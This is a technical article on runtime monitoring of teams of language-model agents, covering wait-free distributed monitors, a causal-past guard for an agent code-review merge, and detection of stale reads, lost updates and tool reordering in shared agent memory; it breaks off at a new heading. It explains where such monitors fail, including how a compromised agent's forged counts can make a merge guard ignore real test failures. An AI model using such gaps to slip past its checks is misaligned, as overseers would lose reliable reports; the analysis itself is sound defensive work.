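In *On distributed monitoring of asynchronous systems* (Diekert and Muscholl, 2012), the only order between actions is a form of happened-before, so nobody can write a rule about which of two concurrent actions came first. A rule can still forbid two actions from being concurrent, such as "A never changes the database layout in parallel with B's data import". But Diekert and Muscholl give a rule of this form as an example of one that local checks don't fully capture. If the layout change and the import are concurrent, neither is in the other's causal past. Only a later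 event that follows both could reveal the breach, and there may never be one. Other rules stated over the causal past are easier to check.

### Announcing each call before making it

Castañeda and Rodríguez's way around the theorem is to put a small wrapper around the service. The wrapper does some work before and after each call:

1. It adds the call to a shared board, under the name of the process that makes it.
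2. It sends the call to the service and receives the reply.
3. It reads the whole board at once.
4. It returns the reply together with everything it found on the board, which is called the *view*.

The views show how the calls lay in time. In the example with the release number, three combinations are possible.

| View with A's write | View with B's read | What follows | B's answer of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
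| The write | The write and the read | The write was over before the read reached the service | Correct |
| The write and the read | The read | The read was over before the write reached the service | Wrong |
| The write and the read | The write and the read | The calls may have overlapped | Acceptable |

The first row holds because, when A's wrapper read the board, A already had its confirmation and B's wrapper had not yet announced B's read call. At least one view always contains both calls because the last wrapper to read the board finds both, as with the last of the wait-free monitors.

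The announcements substitute for the message that A never sent to B. If the revocation and the deployment both go through such wrappers, the records can show that the deployment began after the revocation was complete, which the agents' vector clocks could not show. If the two overlapped, their order remains unknown.

The main use of the wrapper is to check *linearizability*, a standard requirement for shared data that Herlihy and Wing proposed. Each operation takes some time between its call and its reply. A history is linearizable if one can put all the operations in a single order such that

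- every reply is what the object would have given if it had handled the operations one at a time in that order, and
- whenever one operation finished before another began, it comes first.

If A finishes writing 7 and B then starts a read and gets 0, the history is not linearizable. If the two operations overlap, B may get either 0 or 7. *Sequential consistency* is a looser requirement, under which the order only has to preserve each agent's own sequence of operations, so B may read 0 even after A's write is complete. Monitors still cannot check it without the wrapper, because Castañeda and Rodríguez require every beginning of the history to be consistent, and no order is valid for a beginning in which B has read 7 but no agent has started to write it.

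To check more than two operations, a monitor reconstructs a history from the views. Of any two views, one contains the other, so the monitor can go through them from smallest to largest. At each view, it first adds the new calls, then the replies of the operations that returned that view. It raises an alarm if the resulting history isn't linearizable.

Çirisci and colleagues note that this last check takes exponential time in general if the object can be of any kind. *Efficient Decrease-And-Conquer Linearizability Monitoring* (Lee and Mathur, 2024) gives faster algorithms for sets, queues, stacks and priority queues. Their running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the history, but they need unambiguous histories, in which no two operations insert the same value. A queue of tasks for agents meets that condition if every task has a unique name.

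Another difficulty is that the fastest known methods for reading the whole board at a single instant are complex and hard to implement. *Towards Efficient Runtime Verified Linearizable Implementations* (2024) replaces the single-instant read with a simpler step that reads the entries one by one. Castañeda and Rodríguez report that this change makes the reconstruction more complicated.

### Alarms about a run that did not happen

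The wrapper gives each operation three nested intervals. The longest runs from when the monitor hands over the call until the wrapper returns the reply. The middle one, which the monitors use to reconstruct their history, runs from the announcement until the board is read. The shortest runs from the call to the service until the service replies.

Shorter intervals overlap less, which leaves fewer permissible orders. Linearizability can therefore only get harder to satisfy on the way in:

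$$\text{outer history wrong} \Rightarrow \text{reconstructed history wrong} \Rightarrow \text{service's own history wrong}.$$

By the first implication, every violation at the outer boundary eventually leads to an alarm. The reverse doesn't hold, as this run shows.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A's monitor hands the write of 7 to its wrapper, which stalls |
| 10:00:01 | B's monitor hands over the read, and B's wrapper announces it |
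| 10:00:02 | The service replies to B with 7 |
| 10:00:03 | B's wrapper reads the board, finds only the read, and returns the reply |
| 10:00:04 | A's wrapper announces the write and sends it |

From the outside, the write began at 10:00:00 and overlapped the read, so B was allowed to get 7. But the views put the whole read before the write, so the monitors raise an alarm.

Castañeda and Rodríguez allow such alarms under a looser standard, *predictive strong decidability*. A monitor may raise an alarm on a correct history only if the reconstructed history is incorrect and a run with exactly that history would have looked the same to every monitor. Here that would be a run in which A's monitor handed over its write at 10:00:04. That run didn't happen, but it could have, and the wrapped service would have broken the rule in it, so the monitors have in effect predicted a failure.

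The word "predicted" is arguably too weak for this alarm, since in the run above the service did return 7 before it had received the write. By the second implication, an alarm about linearizability always means that the service has done something wrong in the present run. However, the service can also do something wrong without causing an alarm. If both announcements are on the board before the service returns 7 too early, both views contain both calls and no alarm follows.

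Whoever runs the service can therefore trust that an alarm means a real violation, but can't assume that no alarm means no violation. For agents that use the service only through the wrapper, every real violation leads to an alarm, perhaps after a delay, but some alarms concern histories that were correct from those agents' point of view.

Under this standard, monitors can check the linearizability of any object whose operations can be called in every state. Castañeda and Rodríguez also prove that the wrapped service is linearizable exactly when the original is, so the wrapper itself causes no violations. Full strong decidability of linearizability remains impossible even with the wrapper.

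### Eventual properties

The wrapper helps less with promises about what will happen eventually.

| Rule | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizable store or ledger | Not decidable | Predictively strongly decidable |
| Counter that may lag | Weakly decidable | Weakly decidable |
| Counter that may lag but never runs ahead | Not decidable | Predictively weakly decidable |
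| Eventually consistent ledger | Not decidable | Not decidable, even in the predictive weak sense |

The lagging counter does not help, because the difficulty was never the order of events. Whatever the board shows, B's zeros may still be due to a fault or a delay.

The counter in the third row must also never return a number larger than the count of additions made before or during the read. Monitors can't check this on their own because it depends on real-time order, but with the wrapper they can count the additions in the view. If B reads 5 and its view contains four additions, the counter has violated this condition. The result is *predictive weak decidability*, in which a correct history should cause only finitely many alarms. If alarms continue on a correct history, they must be justified as before, by a reconstructed history that is incorrect and could have occurred.

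A ledger is a list to which agents append records, such as a list of approvals. It is eventually consistent if some valid order always explains the replies so far and every record eventually appears in everything that agents read. Castañeda and Rodríguez show that monitors can't check this by constructing a run in stages. Agent A appends a record, and reads omit it until every monitor has raised an alarm. Then the record appears, and the ledger behaves correctly until the alarms stop. Agent A appends another record, and the cycle repeats without end. Every record eventually appears, so the history is correct, but the monitors keep raising new alarms. The calls in this run don't overlap, so the reconstructed history is the real one, and no other run can justify the alarms.

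The counter seems to avoid this only because the additions are assumed to stop. A ledger has to show every record even if agents never stop appending. For a list of approvals, the practical answer is to set a deadline by which each record must appear, or to check the list after the task ends.

### Tool calls that go through a proxy

Many platforms send agents' tool calls through a proxy, a program that forwards each call and returns the reply. If one proxy handles every agent, the theorem doesn't apply, because the theorem requires at least two monitors. The proxy's log shows which replies had arrived before it sent each call, so the proxy can get the intervals directly. It can also delay one call until another has finished. The model fits better when each machine or team has its own proxy, and the proxies then need the board.

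Some of the assumptions carry over. A proxy sees exactly the calls and replies of its own agents, and it runs as ordinary software, so it is more likely to crash than to send false reports. Castañeda and Rodríguez's positive results use only plain reads and writes, so the proxies can simulate the board by exchanging messages, as the wait-free monitors could.

Other assumptions take some effort to meet:

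- **All calls have to pass through a proxy.** A tool that runs on the model provider's servers may bypass it. A single shell command may also read and write many files, and the proxy then has one interval for all of them.
- **Each process makes one call at a time.** If an agent sends three calls at once, the proxy should treat them as the calls of three processes.
- **Every call gets a reply.** If a call times out, the operation is still pending and may or may not have taken effect. The definition of linearizability allows for this, since a checker may either supply the missing reply or leave the operation out.
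- **Runs never end.** An agent's task usually does. A strong verdict still makes sense for a task that ends on Friday, because one alarm settles the matter, but "the alarms eventually stop" doesn't.

The model is also unnecessarily pessimistic in places. It has no clocks, but proxies whose clocks have a known error bound can order calls that are far enough apart in time. It also treats the service as a black box that might do anything. If the database numbers its writes and returns the version number used by each read, the proxies can take the order from those numbers. They then depend on the database to number its writes correctly, which may be acceptable if they are meant to check the agents rather than the database.

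The board can become large if each view lists every call so far. If 950 agents each make one call every 2 seconds, they make 1.7 million calls in an hour. But each agent makes its calls in sequence, so a view can identify them by recording only how many calls it includes from each agent, which takes 950 numbers. The view then resembles a vector clock that also covers agents from which no message has come.

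Because the wrapper reads the board after the reply, it can only report a bad deployment. A gate would also have to read the board before the call. Suppose B's proxy announces the deployment, reads the board, and goes ahead only if it finds no revocation. A's proxy announces the revocation and then reads the board too. Whichever proxy reads last finds both announcements. If B's proxy reads last, it blocks the deployment. If A's proxy reads last, the deployment may already be under way, but A's proxy can request a rollback.

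## A code-review workflow that checks what the merging agent knows

Castañeda and Rodríguez's wrapper collects evidence about which of two agents acted first. A developer can sometimes do without that evidence by instead writing a rule about what an agent had learned by the time it acted. Causal Past Logic (CPL), from May 2026, is a language for such rules. It is part of ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework. A developer describes how language-model agents pass work to each other, and ZipperGen runs each agent's part.

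CPL's main example is a code review. A test agent and a security agent check a proposed change and report to a committing agent, which merges the change into the main code. The committing agent may merge only if both checking agents have cleared the same version and it has learned of no later failure. ZipperGen checks this condition, called a *guard*, when the committing agent decides whether to merge. A guard can block an action, but it never waits for another agent.

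### The merge guard

Suppose the software of each checking agent keeps two fields. One is *status*, which is "checking", "passed" or "failed". The other is *candidate*, the version that the agent's latest result is about. The committing agent has its own *candidate* field for the version it wants to merge. In a slightly simplified form, the guard is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&@\mathit{Test}\big((\mathit{status}\neq \text{failed})\ \mathsf{S}\ (\mathit{status}=\text{passed})\big)\ \land\ @\mathit{Test}.\mathit{candidate}=\mathit{candidate}\\
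\land\ &@\mathit{Sec}\big((\mathit{status}\neq \text{failed})\ \mathsf{S}\ (\mathit{status}=\text{passed})\big)\ \land\ @\mathit{Sec}.\mathit{candidate}=\mathit{candidate}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line checks the test agent's latest event that the committing agent knows about, directly or through others. By that event, the tests must have passed without a later failure, and the result must be for the version the committing agent wants to merge. The second line requires the same of the security agent.

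CPL has three operators for talking about the past.

| Operator | Symbol | When it is true at an event of agent A |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | $\mathsf{Y}\,\varphi$ | φ was true at A's event just before this one |
| Since | $\varphi\ \mathsf{S}\ \psi$ | ψ is true now, or was true at an earlier event of A and φ has been true at every event of A after that |
| At the latest visible event of B | $@B(\varphi)$ | A's causal past contains an event of B, and φ was true at the latest one |

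Developers can nest these operators. For example, $@\mathit{Sec}(@\mathit{Test}(\varphi))$ concerns the latest test event that the security agent had learned of. A guard could use it to require that the security agent had received the test results before clearing the change.

The merge guard requires a passing test result. If it required only that the committing agent know of no test failure, written as $\neg @\mathit{Test}(\mathit{status}=\text{failed})$, the agent could merge a change that nobody has tested. When the committing agent has heard nothing from the test agent, $@\mathit{Test}(\dots)$ is false, so its negation is true.

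The software should change *candidate* only when it records a result. Suppose the test agent has passed version 7 and changes *candidate* to 8 as soon as it starts testing version 8. Its status is now "checking", so the old pass still counts, and the guard lets version 8 through untested.

### What each message carries

The committing agent doesn't need the test agent's log. The test agent's own monitor evaluates the "since" condition at each of its events and passes on the answer. Let $x_k$ be the answer at the test agent's event number $k$, with $x_0$ false. Then

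$$x_k = \text{passed}_k \lor (\neg\,\text{failed}_k \land x_{k-1}),$$

so the monitor has to remember only one earlier value.

| Test agent's event | Status | "Not failed since it passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the tests | checking | false |
| The tests pass | passed | true |
| Starts a second run | checking | true |
| The second run fails | failed | false |
| Starts a third run | checking | false |
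| The third run passes | passed | true |

Every agent has such a monitor, which keeps a vector clock and a table with one row per agent. The row for agent B contains the truth value of every part of the guard, plus any fields the guard needs, as they stood at the latest event of B in the causal past. These entries are called *latest-value views*. At each event, the monitor takes up to four steps:

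1. If the event is the receipt of a message, the monitor compares the message's clock with its own. Wherever the message has the higher count for an agent, the monitor copies that agent's row from the message. It then takes the larger count in each position.
2. It adds 1 to its own agent's count and updates the agent's fields.
3. It evaluates the parts of the guard, from the smallest up to the whole. For "previous" it uses the values from the agent's last event, and for $@B$ it uses B's row.
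4. It stores the results in its own agent's row. If the event is the sending of a message, it attaches the clock and the whole table.

In the following run, each checking agent records a pass for version 7 as its first event and sends a report as its second. The clocks list the test agent, the security agent and the committing agent, in that order.

| Committing agent's event | Clock | Row for the test agent | Row for the security agent | Guard |
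|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects version 7 | (0,0,1) | Empty | Empty | false |
| Receives the test report | (2,0,2) | Cleared version 7 | Empty | false |
| Receives the security report | (2,2,3) | Cleared version 7 | Cleared version 7 | true |
| Chooses to merge | (2,2,4) | Cleared version 7 | Cleared version 7 | true |

At the second event, "previous, the test agent had cleared the change" is false because the committing agent had not yet received the test result at its previous event. This holds even if the tests passed an hour before it selected version 7. The monitor must not use a new message to revise what the agent knew earlier.

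The monitor can handle messages that arrive out of order. If an old report from the test agent arrives after a newer one, the monitor keeps the newer row because the old report has a lower count for the test agent. A marker snapshot, by contrast, requires channels that preserve order.

A monitor's memory use doesn't grow with the number of events, except for the digits in the counters. The full merge guard has 16 parts, so with four agents each table holds 64 truth values and four version numbers. In ZipperGen's prototype, the monitoring data add 1.2 KB to each message. Updating the monitor takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the seconds or minutes a language model takes to act.

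### The correctness theorem

Let $M$ be a complete record of a run, in which every receipt is linked to its sending. Write $M,e \models \varphi$ if φ is true at event $e$ by the definitions of the operators, and let $\mathrm{res}^e_A(\varphi)$ be the value that A's monitor computes when it processes $e$. For every event $e$ of every agent A, and every condition φ that the monitors track,

$$\mathrm{res}^e_A(\varphi)=1 \iff M,e\models\varphi.$$

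The proof shows by induction that each count in the clock equals the number of that agent's events in the causal past (including the current event), and that each row describes the latest of them. The only difficult case is receiving a message. Suppose the committing agent knows of the test agent's first two events, and then receives a message from the security agent that covers the test agent's first four. The first four include the first two, so the committing agent now knows of exactly four events. It is therefore correct to take the larger count and copy its row.

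Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified every step. The theorem covers the algorithm in any single run, however slowly messages travel. It doesn't cover the algorithm's Python implementation, and it doesn't guarantee that a status field is accurate or that the developer chose the right rule. It also doesn't cover whether all agents follow the branch that the committing agent has chosen, which depends on how ZipperGen divides a workflow among them.

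### A failure report in transit

Suppose the test agent reports the pass, then reruns the tests and they fail. It reports the failure at once, but the report is still in transit when the committing agent decides. A log in order of sending would look like this:

| Place in the log | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test agent reports a pass | (2,0,0) |
| 2 | The security agent reports a pass | (0,2,0) |
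| 3 | The test agent reports a failure | (4,0,0) |
| 4 | The committing agent chooses to merge | (2,2,4) |

A monitor that reads the log from top to bottom finds a failure before the merge and objects, but the guard permits the merge. The clocks show that the failure report and the decision are concurrent.

Both answers can be right, as with the causal and real-time readings of "no deployment after a revocation". The guard checks that the committing agent hasn't *learned of* a later failure, while the other monitor checks that no later failure has *occurred*. By Castañeda and Rodríguez's theorem, wait-free monitors can't guarantee a verdict on whether one has occurred.

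Even so, the owner's main branch now contains a change that fails its tests. When the report arrives, the committing agent's row for the test agent changes and the guard becomes false. A later choice in the workflow could respond by undoing the merge. That may be enough for a code repository, where undoing a merge is routine, but not if the merge automatically releases the change to customers.

A short pause before the decision doesn't guarantee that the committing agent has received every failure report already sent. If reports take at most five seconds to arrive and the agent always waits five seconds, it will have every failure report sent before the wait began, but one sent during the wait may still be in transit when the agent decides.

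### Closing the checks first

If the owner wants the stronger rule "merge only after all checks have finished", the agents have to exchange more messages. One way to do it is as follows:

1. The committing agent asks both checking agents to close version 7.
2. Each checking agent lets any running check finish and starts no more on that version. It then sets a field, *closed*, to 7 and replies.
3. The committing agent waits for both replies before it evaluates the guard.

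The guard gets two more conditions:

$$@\mathit{Test}.\mathit{closed}=\mathit{candidate}\ \land\ @\mathit{Sec}.\mathit{closed}=\mathit{candidate}.$$

In the run above, the test agent would have recorded the failure before it replied. The reply would have brought the failure into the committing agent's causal past, so the guard would have been false.

In step 2, the test agent must promise to start no more checks. If it replied only that nothing was running, it could start another run right after replying, and a failure report could again be in transit during the merge. The workflow's code should enforce the promise, since a language model may fail to keep it.

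Closing the checks adds only four messages per merge. The main drawback is that the merge has to wait for the security agent. If the security scan takes 40 minutes, so does the merge, and if the security agent crashes, the merge never happens unless someone steps in. In both cases, the original guard would have allowed the merge based on the earlier clearance.

### What changes when a rule is about knowledge

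Restating a rule over the causal past makes some rules stricter and others looser.

| Rule about real time | Rule about the causal past | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed before the merge | The committing agent had learned of the pass | Stricter, as it blocks the merge while the report of the pass is in transit |
| No test failed before the merge | The committing agent had learned of no failure | Looser, as it permits the merge while the report of the failure is in transit |
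| All checks finished before the merge | The committing agent had learned that all checks were closed | Stricter, as it blocks the merge while a reply is in transit |

An event in an action's causal past also came earlier in real time, so a rule that *requires* such an event guarantees the real-time order too. A rule that *forbids* an event in the causal past does not guarantee that the event had not already occurred, because it may have occurred without the agent hearing of it. Closing the checks solves this by letting the rule require an event that the committing agent can learn of (the closing) instead of the absence of a failure. Prohibitions therefore need the most scrutiny when a list of policies is translated into CPL.

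Diekert and Muscholl studied which rules agents can check from their causal pasts. They call a rule a *local safety* rule if every violation shows in the causal past of some single event. The merge rule is a local safety rule because the causal past of a merge shows whether that merge breaks it. Among rules written in first-order logic, the local safety rules are exactly those of the form "at every event, a certain condition on its past holds". The merge rule, "at every merge, the guard is true", has this form.

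Diekert and Muscholl also proved that a program can determine whether a finite-state rule is *locally monitorable*, meaning that agents can monitor it when each knows only its own causal past. If it is, the program can construct the distributed monitor. The result doesn't carry over directly to ZipperGen, because their agents coordinate through actions that several perform together, while ZipperGen's agents send messages that may be delayed.

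### When agents rarely communicate

The tables attached to CPL's messages go back to *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004). The monitors in that paper attach the information they hold to messages the program already sends, so monitoring adds no messages. They use the tables to detect violations, whereas CPL uses them to choose the next step of a workflow.

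Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum call this method unsound in *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (2018). If processes rarely communicate, the monitors learn very little about each other and may miss some violations. The word is arguably unfair, since Sen and colleagues defined their rules in terms of what a process is aware of, so an unreported failure doesn't violate them. But the practical worry is justified, and it applies to CPL too. If the test agent sends the committing agent one message a day, merges may continue for almost a day after a failure.

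The alternative is to let the monitors send their own messages. In Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum's design, they pass on new observations in a fixed rotation, whether or not the processes communicate. On the simplest randomly generated rules, their monitors averaged between 2.6 and 2.9 steps to reach a verdict. An earlier method by Bauer and Falcone averaged 1.6, but its messages were far larger. The design also assumes a global clock and processes that move in step, and a team of AI agents has neither.

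In *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018), the monitors exchange and combine their memories. The result is the same even if messages arrive out of order or more than once. The monitors also share a round number, so they could establish that the tests failed in round 12 and the merge took place in round 13, even if nobody had told the committing agent about the failure. LangGraph's super-steps could supply such numbers, but agents that work at their own pace have no common rounds.

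*Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014) describes a knowledge-based method that adds synchronisation between processes only when they need to know more. Similarly, the exchange that closes the checks creates messages only when a merge is pending.

### One log for a team that takes turns

A single monitor with a single log avoids these problems, provided the log's order reflects the order of events. *Oroboro*, the tool in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025), checks sequences of tool calls and counts each call as one time step. The demonstration used three agents from a Google tutorial, one to answer questions about the weather, one to say hello and one to say goodbye. One rule is that after control passes to the greeting agent, the next call must be the greeting and the call after that must return control to the weather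 agent.

In ten runs with a strong model, the agents broke no rules. When a much smaller model ran the greeting and farewell agents, they sometimes called tools in the wrong order, and the monitor caught it. The monitor is therefore useful as a regression test when switching to a cheaper model.

As with LumiMAS, the single log is harmless here because the agents take turns. If the weather agent kept working while the greeting agent said hello, a weather lookup could appear in the log between the transfer and the greeting, and the monitor would report a violation even though both agents had behaved properly.

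### Small tests and trusted metadata

There is little evidence that CPL works in practice. Apart from the timings, the tests consist of six short workflows that GPT-6 Astra wrote from plain descriptions, three for each of two tasks. Studies of more workflows are still to come.

In the first task, the last agent in a chain of four had to report a coin toss that the first agent had recorded. The messages contained only a meaningless token, so the result had to travel in the monitoring data. All three workflows reported the result correctly. One drawback is that the monitoring data pass through every agent in between, so a field that a guard uses isn't private even if it's kept out of the messages.

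The second task used the "since" condition from the merge guard. The first agent's status changed three times, which allows 27 histories, and the condition is true in the 13 where the last completed check was a pass. All three workflows eventually gave the right answer for every history, but one attempt had put "since" in the wrong place:

$$@\mathit{Test}(\mathit{status}\neq\text{failed})\ \mathsf{S}\ @\mathit{Test}(\mathit{status}=\text{passed}).$$

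(The agent names here are those of the code review.) The misplaced version follows the committing agent's history instead of the test agent's. Suppose the committing agent receives a message that the tests passed, and the tests then fail and restart before the next message arrives. The latest status it receives is "checking", so the misplaced version remains true even though the correct one is false. Tests the model had written exposed the mistake, and the model fixed the formula. A person could easily make the same mistake and not test for it.

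The size of the monitoring data attached to each message could be a problem for large teams. With a rule of 16 basic conditions, it grew from 1.1 KB with two agents to 17 KB with 32, or about half a kilobyte per extra agent. At that rate, a team of 950 agents would attach around 500 KB to every message. But the merge guard refers to only two other agents, so an implementation could presumably leave out most of the rows. The timings also exclude the work of encoding and sending the data.

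The guarantee depends on correct metadata, and a single false count can make the monitor reject later reports that are true. Suppose a faulty message tells the committing agent that the test agent is at event 9 and has cleared version 7, when it is actually at event 2. The genuine failure report then arrives with a count of 4. Because 4 is less than 9, the monitor treats the report as outdated and keeps the false row. The guard stays true until the monitor receives a report of the test agent's tenth event.

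The faulty message can come from any agent, not just the test agent, since every agent passes on rows about all the others. If the security agent's software is compromised, for example, it can forge test results. If each agent's software digitally signed its own row and count, the others could pass them on but not change them.

*Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) proposes a format for agents' records compatible with *Merkle trees*. A Merkle tree condenses many records into one short code, which changes if anyone alters a record. An auditor who had kept the code could detect later edits to a count or a test result. But if a test agent recorded "passed" without running the tests, the code would still match and its change would still be merged.

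## Stale reads and lost updates in shared agent memory

CPL tracks information that agents send each other in messages. Many agents instead coordinate through shared memory, where one agent writes a plan or a date and others read it later. An agent may think for a minute before acting on what it has read, and by then the memory may have changed.

Khan (2026) illustrates this with a constructed travel-booking example in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. A flight agent reads that the trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, the user has another agent move the trip to 21 June. The flight agent then books a seat for the 14th, which contradicts the plan even though no component has failed.

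### Read, generate, write

In Khan's model, an operation has three phases. First, the agent reads some cells of the shared memory and the list of available tools. It then generates its answer, which takes seconds to minutes. Finally, it commits, meaning all its writes to the memory take effect together and the system appends one record to a log. The length of the log serves as the clock. Because all commits go to one memory, they have a definite order, and the monitor needs neither vector clocks nor a clock error bound.

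Let $r_i$ be the length of the log when operation $i$ reads, and $w_i$ the position of its own record. *Stale generation* occurs if another agent's operation $j$ writes a cell $c$ that $i$ has read, and

$$r_i < w_j < w_i \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{read}_i(c) \neq \mathrm{written}_j(c).$$

Suppose the log has three records when the flight agent reads the date. The date change becomes record 4, and the booking becomes record 5. Since 3 < 4 < 5 and the two dates differ, this is stale generation. The definition is slightly too broad, because if the user moves the trip back to 14 June before the agent commits, the first change still meets the condition even though the booking is correct.

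Khan defines three more anomalies in the same model.

| Anomaly | Definition | Short trace |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom tool | The agent plans to use a tool that disappears before it commits | The agent picks the airline's booking tool, an operator removes the tool, and the agent commits a call to it |
| Causal cascade | An operation stands although it depended on one that the system has since cancelled | A planner writes "Lisbon", a hotel agent reads this and books a room, the system cancels the planner's operation, and the room stays booked |
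| Tool-effect reordering | The effects of one operation occur in a different order than the agent intended | The agent asks to reserve a seat and then charge the card, but the charge goes through first |

Reading from a consistent snapshot doesn't prevent stale generation. The data was correct when the flight agent read it, but became stale afterwards.

### Detectors that are right about the log

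For each anomaly, Khan wrote a detector, a program that checks whether a log contains that anomaly. Here a detector is *sound* if it reports the anomaly only when the log contains it, and *complete* if it never misses one. Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, confirmed that the detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and reordering are sound and complete.

Ordinary logs don't record which operations depended on which, or which ones the system cancelled, so the detector for causal cascades instead looks for an agent that read a value no write in the log had produced. This also flags a trip date that someone entered before logging began. Khan states that the detector catches every cascade, but that seems to require every write to store a different value. If an earlier write that still stands had also stored "Lisbon", the detector would find a source for the hotel agent's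 value and report no cascade.

The guarantees apply only if such a log exists. For each operation, it must record which cells the agent read, their values, when the agent read them, and which tools were available at the start and the end. For reordering, it must also record the order in which the agent issued its calls and the order in which they took effect. The proofs don't cover whether these records are accurate. If the flight agent learned the date from a chat message, the log contains no read of the date, and the detector correctly reports that the log contains no stale generation.

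Stale generation also becomes visible only when the agent commits. In Khan's model, calls to outside services have already taken effect by then, so a gate would have to check the date just before the agent sends the reservation.

### Three workloads and two kinds of protection

Khan ran three small workloads with agents based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In the first runs, which had no protection, stale generation occurred in 100%, 35% and 1% of sessions. Khan then repeated the workloads without protection and with two database methods. With *locking*, an agent reserves cells before reading them, and the system drops any operation that needs a cell another agent has reserved. With *snapshot isolation*, agents don't wait, but when an agent commits a write, the system rejects the commit if anything the agent read has changed. Each percentage in the table is the share of 100 sessions with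 stale generation.

| Workload | First runs | Repeat without protection | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and review: both agents read a document before either writes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Triage: one agent reports a fault, one sets its priority, one resolves it | 35% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| Plan and execute: one agent plans, then the other acts | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

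The top and bottom rows are extremes by design. Editing and reviewing guaranteed the anomaly, and planning before executing almost ruled it out. Only triage left the outcome uncertain. Khan doesn't present any of these rates as an estimate for real deployments.

The remaining 3% came from agents that read but didn't write. The reporting agent wrote its ticket twice. The triage agent read the first version and handed over without writing anything, so it never triggered the check. A stricter form of snapshot isolation also checks operations that only read.

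The top row shows zero stale reviews for both methods only because they discarded the reviewer's write in every session.

Locking made triage 62% more expensive with GPT-4o and 124% more expensive with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the median session took 21.4 seconds instead of 10.5. On the other two workloads, locking cost about as much as no protection. Snapshot isolation showed no clear extra cost on any workload in these runs. In a more sensitive comparison of matched sessions, it used about 8% more tokens for planning and executing, but that experiment imposed a 5% chance of rejection on each commit, so the 8% is not a general estimate.

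The rate at which the system rejects commits matters more. In another test, with up to 16 agents competing for the same cells, the proportion of extra tokens was about 1.08 times the rejection rate, or roughly one repeated generation per rejection. A 50% rejection rate therefore means about 54% more tokens.

The evidence on the other anomalies is more artificial. In scripted runs, phantom tools and reordering occurred 1,000 times out of 1,000 without protection and never with it. Khan tested cascades in 600 sessions with real models, in which a supervising agent could withdraw a plan after another agent had acted on it. Supervisors withdrew 120 plans. Results that depended on a withdrawn plan survived every time without protection but never with it, because the protected system cancelled the dependent work too.

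Khan also built six scenarios modelled on published templates for agent teams, to test whether stale generation occurs when nobody designs for it. It occurred in 90 of 100 sessions in which the agents shared a workspace, and in none of the 500 in which they only called separate tools. But some of the differences were slight, as in one flagged session where the main change was from "Plan and execute" a project to "Continue executing" it.

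### Whether the stale value mattered

Khan assumes that what a model reads determines what it writes, but real models can give different answers to the same input. A detector flags an operation because two recorded values differ, even though the agent might have written the same thing after reading the new value.

Khan accepts this objection and narrows the claim. The definitions and proofs concern recorded histories and never use the assumption, which is needed only to infer from "the agent read an outdated value" that "the outdated value changed the result". Khan adds that some workflow systems enforce determinism by replaying recorded runs after a failure. That seems a weak defence, since a replay repeats what the agent did after reading 14 June and doesn't show what it would have done after reading 21 June.

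It is better to measure how the stale value affected decisions. Khan gave agents from flagged sessions the same context again, but replaced the stale value with the fresh one, and compared the decisions.

| Agent | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, who assesses the shared document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer, who reads a priority but also the ticket itself | 18 of 33 |
| Editor, who writes a text without relying on the document | 0 of 100 |

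Every editing and reviewing session contained stale generation, but only 43 of the 143 flags mattered. Random variation in a model's answers would also raise these numbers, but the editor's result of zero suggests that such variation was rare. A language model judged whether the free-text answers expressed different decisions, and it agreed with a human in 59 of 60 cases.

In all these cases the stale value was an empty cell that the agent had read before anyone wrote to it. The flight example is different because the old date looks usable. In a separate triage test with two real values, 150 of 200 decisions changed, mostly when the values fell on either side of a priority boundary. Khan suggests attaching such a rate of changed decisions to each flag, based on the agent's role. A gate could then hold back a reviewer with outdated information and let an editor continue.

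### Faults in released software

Deer-flow is an agent application from ByteDance, built on LangGraph. Users reported that its to-do list disappeared when the agents finished working. The project's own test traced this to a later step whose update left the to-do field empty. By default, LangGraph keeps the last value written, so the empty field replaced the list. Khan reproduced the fault with two to-do items, and both vanished without an error.

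This is a *lost update*, in which one write silently overwrites another. Khan doesn't count it as stale generation. It can happen even when two agents aren't working at once, because the overwriting step can run in a later round. A barrier therefore doesn't prevent it. The fix is a rule that merges values instead of replacing them. When the developers added one, it clashed with another component that had declared the same field differently, and removing the rule brought the fault back.

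LangGraph stops with an error if two nodes write the same field in the same round without a merge rule. Khan found 34 outside projects with reports or proposed changes that mention this error. Updates that are lost silently produce no error message to search for.

Letta, a system that gives agents lasting memory, lost updates when agents wrote at the same time. In each of six rounds, Khan asked four agents to add a step to a shared plan simultaneously. Only 6 of the 24 additions survived, as expected if only the last write was kept each round. Letta's documentation warns of such losses and advises giving each agent its own section. Khan hasn't found a deployed framework that keeps an agent working from an old value throughout a long generation, which the flight example requires.

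Reordering also occurred in LangGraph, whose ToolNode component starts all the tool calls a model requests in one turn together, so they take effect in the order they finish. Khan asked models to set up a service using five tools, which create a database, prepare its structure, load data, build a search index and switch on live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested several calls at once in all 30 turns, and in 22 of them the calls took effect out of order. In some runs, live traffic was on before the database existed. Llama 3.2 triggered the fault in 2 of 30 turns, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, because it requested one tool at a time.

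The tools only simulated their effects and delays, so these numbers are little evidence of how often the fault would occur in real services. The fault itself is real, but it doesn't show in the transcript. In all 33 turns with several calls, ToolNode returned the results in the order of the requests, regardless of the order in which the effects occurred, so a monitor that reads the transcript finds nothing wrong. The monitor also needs the time of each effect, from the tool or from the software that runs it. Making each call wait for the previous one removed the fault in all 33 turns, but the calls no longer ran in parallel.

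### Finding out what an agent has read

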